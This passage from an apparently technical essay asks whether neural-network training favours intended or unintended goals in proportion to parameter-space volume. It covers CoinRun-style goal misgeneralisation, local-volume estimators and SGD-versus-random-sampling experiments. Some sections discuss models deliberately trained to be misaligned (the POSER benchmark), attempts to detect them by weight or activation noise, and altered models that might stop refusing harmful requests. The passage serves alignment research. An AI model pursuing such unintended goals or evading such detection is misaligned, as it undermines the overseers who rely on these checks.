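Refusing harmful requests is a disposition and need not reflect a goal. Still, the result exposes a gap in experiments that select altered models by their scores. Gröger and colleagues, for instance, kept the altered models that did best at school mathematics, but did not select directly for or against refusing harmful requests. Some of the models they kept could have stopped refusing such requests without any effect on their scores.

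### How to measure the split directly

None of these experiments gives the goal split among competent networks under random sampling. An experiment that did, and compared it with the split after training, could go as follows:

1. Build a task in which two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training level, and which is easy enough for random networks to solve fairly often. Fix the architecture, the sampling distribution and the pass mark in advance.
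2. Draw networks at random, score them on the training levels, and keep every network that passes. Keeping only the best would change the pass mark.
3. Draw further networks from the same distribution and train them with a gradient method on the same levels. Stop each one when it first reaches the pass mark, since the split may change at higher scores.
4. Test both groups on levels where the goals require different actions. Check that the networks have kept their ability, allow for objects they reach by accident, and include a category for networks that pursue neither goal consistently.
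5. Compare the odds between the two goals in the two groups.

With 300 competent networks in each group and a roughly even split, a difference of less than about eight percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Repeating the experiment with other architectures and sampling distributions would show how much the answer depends on them.

For a very small task, one can work out the random half of the experiment exactly. Imagine an agent on a straight track that runs from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right end. Its network receives the agent's position x and the coin's position c, and moves the agent right if

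ax + bc + d > 0

and left otherwise. The weights a and b and the bias d are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. In training, the coin is always at the right end, so c = 1. In the test, the coin is at the left end, so c = −1, and "reach the coin" and "go right" require opposite moves.

A network is competent if it moves right from every position when c = 1, which requires b + d > |a|. In the test, it heads for the coin from every position if b − d > |a|, and goes right from every position if d − b > |a|. Otherwise, its direction depends on its position. Because b + d and b − d are statistically independent, competence does not change the odds that b − d is positive. The two goals are therefore equally common among competent networks.

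The table compares this network with two small variations. Both remove the bias, and the second also measures positions from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end.

| Network | Competent | Of these, reach the coin | Of these, go right | Of these, depends on position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bias, positions from −1 to 1 | 30% | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| No bias, positions from −1 to 1 | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
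| No bias, positions from 0 to 1 | 37.5% | 33% | 67% | 0% |

In the second row, reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the move, so a network that goes right towards a coin at the right end must go left towards a coin at the left end. In the third row, the coin's position in the test is zero, so the coin's weight has no effect and the sign of *a* determines the direction. The competence volume changes only moderately between the three versions, but the share of competent networks that seek the coin ranges from a third to all of them.

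In the version with a bias, the coin's position and the bias input are both always 1 during training, so plain gradient descent changes b and d by the same amount. The difference b − d therefore keeps its starting value, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Trained networks would be equally likely to have either goal, as randomly drawn networks are, and each network's goal would depend largely on its starting weights.

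This match isn't guaranteed in the third version, because each gradient step that makes moving right more likely also raises a, unless the agent is at the left end. Since a determines the goal, training can change how likely each goal is even though every training level rewards both equally.

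## Estimating the volume around one trained network

Random guessing can measure the competence volume of a task like CartPole, but no feasible number of random draws would produce a working image classifier or language model. To estimate a volume that small, one can start from a trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. Scherlis and Belrose do this as follows:

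1. Choose a trained network as the *anchor*.
2. Set a limit on how much its behaviour may change. They use the average KL divergence between the output probabilities of the anchor and those of the altered network on a set of test inputs, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats. That is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time.
3. Pick a random direction in parameter space and search along it for the distance r at which the change reaches the limit.
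4. Repeat this for many directions and convert the distances into a volume.
5. To make the estimate more accurate, choose flat directions, in which the weights can move a long way, more often than chance would, and correct for having done so.

The anchor's neighbourhood is every weight setting that a straight line from the anchor can reach without crossing the limit. Its size is the *local volume*. If the network has n weights, the neighbourhood's ordinary geometric volume is

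V = Bₙ × (average of rⁿ over all directions),

where Bₙ is the volume of a ball of radius one in n dimensions. With two weights and the same r in every direction, this is the area of a circle, πr².

Because the geometric volume can be infinite, Scherlis and Belrose replace rⁿ with a sum of the sampling distribution's density along the line from the anchor to the edge. This gives the probability that a random draw lands in the neighbourhood, which depends on the neighbourhood's location as well as its shape. If training has moved the weights far from the values random draws usually give, the probability is small even when the neighbourhood is wide.

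### Why the simple estimate is too small

Without step 5, the estimate is correct on average, but almost every run gives a number that is far too small. The cause is the exponent n. With 4,810 weights, a direction in which r is twice as long contributes 2^4810 times as much, a number with 1,448 digits. A few directions with very large r can hold nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

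Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbourhood in 4,810 dimensions is an ellipsoid with a radius of 10 along half of its axes and 1 along the other half. Its volume is 10 to the power of 2,405 times that of the unit ball. A random direction points partly along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance to the edge, which is almost always close to 1.41. That distance gives an estimate of about 10 to the power of 714, which is too small by roughly 1,690 orders of magnitude. Estimates from individual directions would vary by a few tens of orders of magnitude, so even thousands of them would hardly reduce the error.

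The correction requires guessing which directions are flat. Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and a weight whose gradients have stayed small can probably change a lot with little effect. Scherlis and Belrose stretch their random directions towards such weights, then divide each direction's contribution by a factor that cancels the extra sampling. They could not fully explain why estimates based on the full matrix of the KL divergence's second derivatives were very similar to uncorrected ones, while using only the diagonal worked about as well as Adam's averages.

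Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by ten orders of magnitude is at most one in ten billion. Of two estimates for the same neighbourhood, the larger is therefore almost certainly better. But the estimates give only a lower bound, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their best estimates are to the true volumes.

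### One behaviour of one language model

The method was tested on a network with 4,810 weights that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million. On the digit network, the final estimate from 3,000 sampled directions was very close to the largest value from any single direction. On the two larger networks, the correction raised the estimate to several standard deviations above most of the uncorrected values.

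For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability of drawing a network in the neighbourhood is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or nearly 12 orders of magnitude per weight. By this estimate, specifying the behaviour takes about 1.2 billion bits of information, yet storing the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes only about one billion. So either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the sampling distribution makes the trained weights extremely improbable, and quite possibly both.

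The figure is the volume of one behaviour, not of all competent language models. A model that predicted text just as well but with slightly different probabilities would fall outside the neighbourhood. So would a copy of Pythia with two neurons swapped, unless a straight line from the original happened to reach it. Including the swapped copies would barely change the exponent of 360 million, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10 to the power of 2,568 possible orderings. The number of different but equally competent behaviours is unknown, so the competence volume could be larger than this neighbourhood by any number of orders of magnitude.

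### Networks trained to fail on held-out data

Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinarily trained version of the image classifier with one they call "poisoned", whose loss had an extra term that rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low loss on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new ones.

By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume. Scherlis and Belrose found this even when they measured behaviour only on training images, where the two networks performed equally well. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, which is also when the loss on ordinary validation images and the loss on the separate set diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra term at first only slowed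 the network's learning. Local volume tends to shrink as a network learns, so a network that has learned less usually has a larger volume.

The poisoned network had to classify the training images correctly while getting similar images wrong, which is harder than classifying all of them correctly. An unintended goal need not be more demanding than the intended one. For example, the goal "go right" in CoinRun doesn't require the network to recognise a coin. So the small volume of poisoned networks is only weak evidence that misaligned networks would also have small volumes.

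### More data and smaller volumes

A network that behaves well can also have a small volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They measured each network's volume on the same 60 images, counting the weight settings around it that kept the loss on those images below 0.1. Every network fitted the 60 images. The networks trained on only those images had the largest volumes and got about 67% of new digits right, while those trained on all 60,000 had much smaller volumes and got about 98% right. The same pattern appeared with small colour photographs.

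These volumes aren't directly comparable with the figure for Pythia, because the limit was on the loss, the volume was geometric, and there was no correction towards flat directions. But the differences were large, and they appeared with both 50 and 500 random directions.

When Fan and colleagues measured each network on its training data, the longest distance to the edge shrank as a power of the number of images. For the main digit network the exponent was about −0.18, so a thousand times as much data cut the distance to about 28% of its earlier value. In a network with 200,000 weights, roughly the size of theirs, that reduces the volume by about 110,000 orders of magnitude.

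They also did a version of the poisoning experiment with mislabelled images. Adding even a few per cent usually reduced the volume noticeably, and by more than adding the same number of correctly labelled images. Both kinds of extra data shrink the volume, although one improves the network and the other makes it worse, so volume seems to reflect how much a network had to fit more than whether what it learned was good.

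Among networks trained on the same data, larger volumes often go with better results. Training with smaller batches of images produced larger volumes and higher test accuracy, and so did a method designed to find flat regions. An exception was a network learning arithmetic modulo 97 from about a third of the possible examples. Training it for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500 hardly changed its training loss but dramatically raised its accuracy on new examples, while its volume steadily shrank. A larger volume therefore doesn't always mean better behaviour, even among networks that are about equally competent on the same training data.

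### What a comparison between goals would require

Comparing the volumes around an aligned and a misaligned network would require that both have the same training score. Volume falls during training, so the less trained network could have the larger volume whatever its goal.

The limit on behaviour would also have to cover situations where the goals lead to different actions. For example, in the straight-track version without a bias and with positions from 0 to 1, 37.5% of random networks are competent, and they form a single wedge in parameter space. If the limit only requires competence in training, a coin-seeking anchor and a right-going anchor both have the whole wedge as their neighbourhood, so both get a volume of 37.5%. If the limit also requires networks to make the same choice as the anchor when the coin is at the left end, the volume is 12.5% for the coin-seeking anchor and 25%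 for the right-going one.

A strict limit on KL divergence has the opposite fault, because it would put coin-seeking networks that jump at different moments into different neighbourhoods. The goal volume is the total volume of all these neighbourhoods, with any overlap counted once, so one goal can have a larger volume than another even if each of its neighbourhoods is small. Fan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why training sometimes found networks with relatively small volumes.

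Precision is another obstacle. Telling whether one goal is ten times as common as another requires an error below one in the estimated exponents. For networks like Pythia 31M, the exponents are in the hundreds of millions, and the uncorrected estimates can be wrong by millions.

Pakman and colleagues estimate total volumes directly instead of summing over neighbourhoods. For binary networks, they use a sampling algorithm from physics to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training and test accuracy. In principle, replacing test accuracy with the share of levels on which a network goes for a moved coin would give the goal volumes of a small agent without choosing an anchor.

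### A test on deliberately misaligned models

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed their estimator, tried it on POSER, a benchmark for detecting models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The group expected a strategising model to be more sensitive to changes in its weights, which would give it a smaller local volume.

An earlier method had worked well on this benchmark by adding random noise to the models' hidden states. EleutherAI reproduced that result: large amounts of noise changed the outputs of misaligned models more than those of aligned ones. When the noise was added to the weights instead, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less on average, which corresponds to slightly larger volumes. The difference was too small and inconsistent to tell the two kinds of model apart reliably. Applying the weight noise only to the layer used in the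 hidden-state test didn't make the two methods agree.

EleutherAI also used local volume to look for inputs on which a model behaved abnormally. Treating a small volume as a warning sign scored 0.38, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best existing method scored 0.76. In separate experiments on modular addition, the group found that networks with two different activation functions had similar local volumes, although networks with one of the functions generalised more often. After these results, the group had no plans to continue this line of research.

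The POSER test measured the neighbourhoods of particular models and did not add up all the neighbourhoods that share a goal. It is evidence against using local volume to detect misalignment, but it gives little evidence about whether aligned or misaligned goals have more volume in total.

### The local learning coefficient

Other researchers compare solutions by the *local learning coefficient*, the exponent λ in the scaling law V(ε) ~ ε^λ, where V is volume and ε is the tolerated loss. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the corresponding coefficient for a global minimum as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε halves.

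Researchers estimate λ by taking random steps in the weights near the trained network, with a pull towards low loss, and measuring how far the loss rises on average. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates, which is an advantage over volume when comparing networks. But λ measures how fast a region shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases, not its size, so a region with a higher λ can still be the larger one at a given tolerance.

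Wang and Murfet used the coefficient to influence which of two rules a network learned. Their networks had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Wang and Murfet could tell which rule it had learned by testing it on the omitted strings.

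When two rules have equal loss, Bayesian learning multiplies the odds of the rule with the lower coefficient by roughly n raised to the difference between their coefficients, where n is the number of training examples. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that both rules classify correctly but that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They trained 100 networks on the original data and another 100 after adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. With the original data, most of the networks compared the counts, and the average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%. The added strings raised the coefficient of the nesting rule. All 100 networks trained with them compared the counts, and the average accuracy fell to 0.4%.

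They also added strings meant to raise the counting rule's coefficient. Average accuracy rose to 50%, but not for the predicted reason. Both rules' coefficients fell, and the nesting rule's fell further. The results fit the idea that training favors rules with lower coefficients, though the added strings could also have influenced training in some other way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as an open question whether this theory predicts what gradient descent selects.

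Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurements for learned goals in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained agents to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of the training levels and could be anywhere in the grid in the rest. Most agents went through three stages. The table gives the estimated coefficient for each stage, averaged over 25 training runs.

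| Behaviour | Average coefficient | Standard deviation between estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Heads for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The corner-seeking policy has a much lower coefficient than the cheese-seeking one, which is expected if the unintended goal is simpler. But the two policies are not equally competent, because the corner-seeking agent misses much of the cheese in the mixed levels. If the cheese were always in the corner, both policies would earn the same reward, and the coefficients could be quite different from these. The loss would no longer penalise changes that made a cheese-seeking agent miss cheese elsewhere.

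## Whether gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to their volume

Even if we knew the exact goal volumes, we could use them to predict the goals of trained networks only if training tended to end in the larger volumes. Let S be a set of training data and f a function that fits it. If we draw random weights and keep only those that fit S, we get f with probability P_B(f | S), which is the Bayesian posterior probability of f with the sampling distribution as the prior. If we instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from many random starting points, we get f with probability P_SGD(f | S). SGD is the usual version of gradient descent and calculates each step from a small batch of the data.

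Under the strong form of the volume hypothesis, these two probabilities are equal for every f, so training amounts to sampling from the posterior. Under the weak form, the chance that training ends in a region of parameter space only follows the region's volume, so training reaches much larger regions much more often.

An argument about goals needs a stronger form of the claim when the volumes are closer. If CoinRun policies that seek the coin had a million times the volume of policies that go right, the weak form would be enough to predict that most trained networks seek the coin. If the ratio were two to one, we would need something close to the strong form to predict which goal is more common after training.

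### Comparing probabilities function by function

Valle Pérez and colleagues needed an assumption like the strong form to derive a guarantee about generalisation, so they assumed that SGD samples the zero-error region nearly uniformly. They tested this on their small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. They chose a target function, trained the network on many different samples of its values, and recorded how often training produced each function that fit the sample. Plain SGD didn't reach zero error on this task, so they used two variants of it. The frequencies agreed closely with estimates of the same functions' probabilities under random sampling, though with some scatter. The researchers called the evidence promising and said the question needed much further work.

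Some of the same researchers later ran a much larger comparison, reported in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). They trained networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using the same 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection, for every network. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and training stopped after the first pass through the data that left no errors. The researchers then recorded how each network labelled 100 test images, and they counted two networks as computing the same function if they labelled all 100 in the same way. That allows 2^100 functions, or about 10^30, and a network of this size can in principle produce any of them while still labelling every training image correctly.

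Across a million repeated training runs, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results, and the same functions accounted for 90% of the probability under random sampling. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. An average function has a probability of about 10^-30, so both methods are vastly more likely to produce one of these few functions than an average one. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

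Drawing random weights until a network classifies 10,000 images correctly is infeasible, so the random side of the comparison relied on an approximation. As a random network's layers get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process, which researchers can calculate from the architecture. Conditioning that distribution on the training labels gives a distribution over labels for the test images, and Mingard and colleagues sampled from it a million times. The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In the main experiment, it also treated the labels as numbers to match, −1 and 1, rather than only requiring the correct class for each image.

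The agreement is impressive, but it partly reflects how easy the task is. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images are much harder than others, and that a network's errors on different images are roughly independent. With an error rate below 2%, most networks miss only a few of the 100 images, so agreement about functions is largely agreement about which few images are hard.

### Where the agreement weakens

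The details of training matter somewhat. Under the strong form they shouldn't, because the posterior doesn't depend on how anyone trains the network. With Adam, the average test error on the digits was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the large batches lowered the error to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. That is fair next to a range of 10^30 functions, but the larger batch size still more than doubled the error.

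The agreement weakened much more when 20% of the training images had random labels. The test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for random sampling. The functions that both methods found held 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training. So training did find the functions with large volumes, but about three quarters of the time it ended at functions that random sampling did not find.

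Mingard and colleagues explain both results by distinguishing the volume of f from its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting weights from which training arrives at f. The two can differ in size, but if one function's volume is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, its basin is probably larger too. With random labels the volumes are less unequal, so other influences on training can determine the outcome.

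This argument supports the weak form, and it helps little when volumes are similar. In the straight-track example, the two goals' volumes differed by at most a factor of two when both were possible, which is far too small a difference for the argument to apply.

### Guess and check on small tasks

Guess and check doesn't need a Gaussian process, but it works only with very little data. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, along with other methods that never calculate a gradient. On small training sets, these methods reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the training method, and proposed the volume hypothesis to explain why.

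Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the match to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, both for guessing and for initializing SGD. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. With those starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, while guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check hardly changed.

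The scale of the weights affects SGD through the loss. If the score for the right class exceeds the score for the wrong one by g, the loss on that image is log(1 + e^−g). Large weights produce large scores, so g might already be 10 when the network first classifies an image correctly. The loss and its slope are then both about 0.00005, and training practically stops, even if the boundary between the classes passes close to some of the images. The scale doesn't affect guess and check here, just as it didn't on CartPole, because rescaling a layer changes no classification.

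Peleg and Hein also disputed Chiang and colleagues' claim that wider random networks generalise better. Chiang and colleagues had compared networks of different widths at the same "normalised" loss, which they calculated after dividing the outputs by a product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein pointed out that this product isn't comparable across widths. When they divided instead by how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Measured by plain test accuracy, which avoids the problem, extra width made little difference to random networks but clearly helped SGD. Adding layers made random networks worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference.

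These results contradict the strong form for small training sets. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 in their experiment, so both papers can be right about the cases they tested.

### A proof that width can hurt

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The table has low rank, which means that a few patterns of rows and columns generate all of it. The model's estimate is a product of several weight matrices, much like a network with several layers. Many tables fit the measurements, and a model generalises if it also predicts measurements it hasn't seen.

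For one class of activation functions, they proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider. In the limit, fitting the training data doesn't improve the chance of good generalisation at all:

P(generalises | fits the data) − P(generalises) → 0.

The reason is that the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent normal variables, so learning some combinations of them gives no information about the rest. Earlier researchers had proved that gradient descent recovers the table in a two-layer case of this kind with small starting weights. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, this is the first case in which guess and check has been proven to do worse than gradient descent.

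Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so if the true table has rank one, random products that fit the data tend to be right. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for products rescaled to a fixed size, the chance of failure is at most a constant divided by the number of layers.

The width theorem keeps the required training error fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't rule out that guess and check would work at each width under a stricter requirement. The depth theorem covers only models without an activation function, and it conflicts with what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers, where greater depth made results worse. These results suggest that no general rule connects the size of a network to how well random sampling imitates training.

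### Estimating volumes with more data

Physicists have methods for measuring volumes too small to find by random sampling. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among weight settings with no training errors, the most common group had very high test accuracy. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks by simulating the weights as moving particles. "Entropy" here is the logarithm of volume. At low training loss, the test performance with the most volume generally matched or beat that of networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded in wide ones.

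Since these experiments used much more data than Peleg and Hein did, Pakman and colleagues looked at the range in between. They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, so there are 2 to the power of 75,958 possible networks, and a uniform draw gives each the same probability. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates it as follows:

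1. Start with some network and assume that g is the same for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if that ratio exceeds one. The walk therefore avoids pairs that seem common and moves readily to pairs that seem rare.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor larger than one, which makes the walk less likely to stay there.
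5. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue. Stop when the factor is almost one.

If the estimate of g is correct, the walk spends equal time on every pair, however rare. Uneven visits show that the estimate is still wrong, and step 4 corrects it. Pakman and colleagues saved time by covering only networks with at most five training errors and a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak, but the longest run still took 645 hours.

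Guess and check would usually produce a network with the most common test accuracy among those with no training errors. The table compares that accuracy, in per cent, with the accuracy from gradient training for the smallest network. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. Both tasks have ten classes, so picking a class at random would score 10%. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training data at each step.

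| Data | Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

On MNIST, SGD's lead over random sampling fell from 27.4 points with 30 images to 6.7 points with 600.

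### What a shrinking gap implies

Most of the decline in SGD's lead happened between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, the lead grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. These increases may be noise, since they were about one point or less and SGD's accuracy often varied by several points between runs. Still, the data don't show the lead falling steadily toward zero.

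The gap also looks different as a ratio of errors. With 30 MNIST images, random networks made about 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained with full-batch gradient descent. With 600 images, both kinds made fewer errors, but the ratio rose to almost 2.2. Under SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Whether random sampling is catching up with training therefore depends on the measure and on the version of gradient descent.

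A small difference in accuracy can also hide a large difference in probability. The curves of log g against test accuracy became more sharply peaked as the training sets grew, so a network a few points better than the typical one became rarer relative to it. If the curve is roughly a parabola with curvature κ, a network that is Δ points above the peak is less common than the peak by a factor of

exp(κΔ² / 2).

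SGD's lead in accuracy on MNIST shrank by a factor of about 4.1, so its square, Δ², shrank by a factor of about 17. Networks as good as SGD's became less atypical only if the curvature grew by a smaller factor than that. The parabola is a crude approximation far from the peak, but it shows why a gap in accuracy doesn't translate directly into a gap in probability.

Any remaining gap is a counterexample to the strong form, since sampling from the posterior would give the same average accuracy as guess and check. The experiments are some evidence against the weak form but don't refute it. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulates. Extrapolating to a language model would be a guess, because the experiments stopped at 600 images and used binary weights. Such weights require an unusual training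 method that stores ordinary weights and rounds them to −1 or 1 whenever it runs the network.

### Simplicity bias as the common cause

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume isn't the basic explanation for why random networks that fit the data generalise. Whether a solution generalises depends on the data it is later applied to, so saying that good solutions have large volumes partly restates what needs explaining. Simplicity bias, by contrast, depends only on the architecture and the sampling distribution. If simple functions have large volumes and the true pattern in the data is simple, solutions with large volumes will generalise.

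Valle Pérez and colleagues derive the bias from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs. For a simple map with many inputs per output, the probability of an output x under random inputs satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b),

where K(x) is approximately the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b depend on the map. The parameter-function map is such a map, with functions as its outputs. Each extra bit of description lowers the ceiling on the function's probability by a constant factor. The result gives only a ceiling, so a simple function can still be rare.

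The step from large volumes to generalisation is a matter of filtering. A network with a true error rate of ε gets n random training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n. If a fraction p of random networks fits the data, then the share of fitting networks with an error rate of ε or more is at most about

(1 − ε)^n / p.

With ε = 5%, n = 600 and p = one in a million, the bound is about four in 100 million, so practically every fitting network is good. With ε = 20%, n = 16 and p = one in a thousand, the bound is 28, which rules out nothing. A simple target pattern keeps p from being too small, and more examples make it harder for bad networks to pass by luck. Both are needed, which is consistent with the poor results of guess and check with 16 images.

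Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a guarantee of this type for networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a small network with width w and depth d computes the true function, and that someone draws the weights of a larger network, with width W and depth D, uniformly from all those that fit n examples. The error rate is then, with high probability, at most of the order of

wdWD / n,

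ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof places the small network inside the large one and shows that the remaining weights can vary in a great many ways without disturbing it. All those variations together give the true function a large volume. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 5, wdWD is 150,000, while the large network has over four million weights. The number of examples needed therefore grows with something much smaller than the size of the network. They also proved a weaker guarantee for data with some corrupted labels.

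This shows that good generalisation doesn't require a clever training method, so the good generalisation of trained networks is weak evidence about how training selects among solutions. It doesn't show that SGD behaves like a uniform draw. It is also consistent with what Alexander and colleagues proved about width. The bound grows with W, so for a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing once W is large enough.

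### Unequal sampling within one valley

Gradient descent can favor some settings out of proportion to their volume, even among settings that all fit the data and lie in one connected region, or valley. Peleg and Hein showed this by starting SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD nearly always moved them to settings with better test accuracy. Afterwards they looked no different from networks trained in the usual way.

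SGD could keep lowering the loss after the network classified every training image correctly, because the loss log(1 + e^−g) keeps falling as the margin g grows. Training therefore continues to push the boundary between the classes away from the training images. Guess and check accepts any network that makes no training errors, however narrow its margins, so it doesn't share this preference for wide margins, which often come with better generalisation.

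Gradient descent can sample solutions unequally even among those with exactly zero loss. For example, suppose a model with two weights, a and b, outputs ax + by. Its only training example has x = y = 1 and a target of 1, so the loss is zero along the line a + b = 1. Gradient descent changes a and b equally, as it did with b and d on the straight track, so a − b keeps its starting value. That value is the trained model's output on the test input x = 1, y = −1.

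If someone draws both weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and keeps the pairs that fit, this output is above 1 or below −1 in about 48% of cases. Gradient descent gives the same figure if it starts from the same distribution. But if it starts from weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, it produces such an output only once or twice in a trillion runs. The number of random draws that fit does not explain this difference. The result depends on where training starts, because all the solutions lie on one line and have the same loss, so gradient descent does not move the weights along that line.

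Noise could in principle spread the weights out. If each step of gradient descent included a small random push of equal strength in every direction, then under some further conditions the weights would eventually visit each setting in proportion to a posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues note that the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, so SGD doesn't converge exactly to that distribution, and that even the idealised process might take far too long. SGD's noise comes from differences between batches, and in the two-weight model it vanishes on the valley floor, where there is no error left to correct.

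Step size also biases which solutions gradient descent finds. If the loss across a valley rises as hx²/2, a step with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηh)x. When ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights leave that part of the valley. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent can't settle where h is above 200. University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research that links such instabilities to the flat solutions that training tends to find. Flat regions often have more volume too, so this bias may favour the same solutions as random sampling does, but not necessarily by the same factor. A local-volume estimate measures the neighbourhood of a trained network, so it can't establish how likely training was to reach that network.

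These biases don't always help. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training data and only much later gets new examples right. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that solutions that generalise well have a particularly large advantage in volume on such tasks, yet gradient methods can trap the network among solutions that don't generalise. The paper compares this to a liquid that cools so fast that it hardens into glass before its molecules can form a crystal. Random sampling would do better here than ordinary training, at least until the network groks.

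### From classifiers to goals

Test accuracy is an average, so two methods can have the same accuracy while producing different functions. Mingard and colleagues saw this when they added a third method, the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its average error on the digits was 1.69%, between the 1.61% of random sampling and the 1.88% of SGD, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's results.

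Rare functions are harder still to compare. In the main digit experiment, 97.7% of the SGD runs ended in functions that also appeared in the random sample, but about one run in 43 ended in a function that a million random samples never produced. On this task, that might mean an unusual mistake on one or two digits. For goals, the same difference could matter a great deal, since a goal very rare among random competent networks might not be equally rare among trained ones.

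A more basic problem is that these experiments define functions by their behaviour on data like the training data. If researchers applied the method of Mingard and colleagues to CoinRun and recorded the moves on 100 ordinary levels, a policy that seeks the coin and one that goes right could count as the same function. Training and random sampling could then find each function equally often but differ in how often they produce each goal. Adding levels with the coin in other places would distinguish the two policies, but agreement on ordinary levels gives no assurance of agreement on the new ones.

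The filtering argument has the same limit, because filtering only removes networks that make errors on the kind of data used in training. A right-going policy makes no errors on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, so ε is zero and (1 − ε)^n stays at one however many levels are used. Madhow and Wang's guarantee likewise covers new examples from the same distribution as the training data. More data of the same kind can bring the accuracy of random sampling and gradient descent closer together without making either more likely to produce the intended goal.

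Real networks are far more complicated than the two-weight model, but training and random sampling can differ in the same way whenever the training data leaves some direction unconstrained and the test depends on that direction. Moving the coin is such a test. Training a policy by reward adds a further complication, because the policy's actions affect which data it learns from.

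## How reinforcement learning chooses among equally rewarded policies

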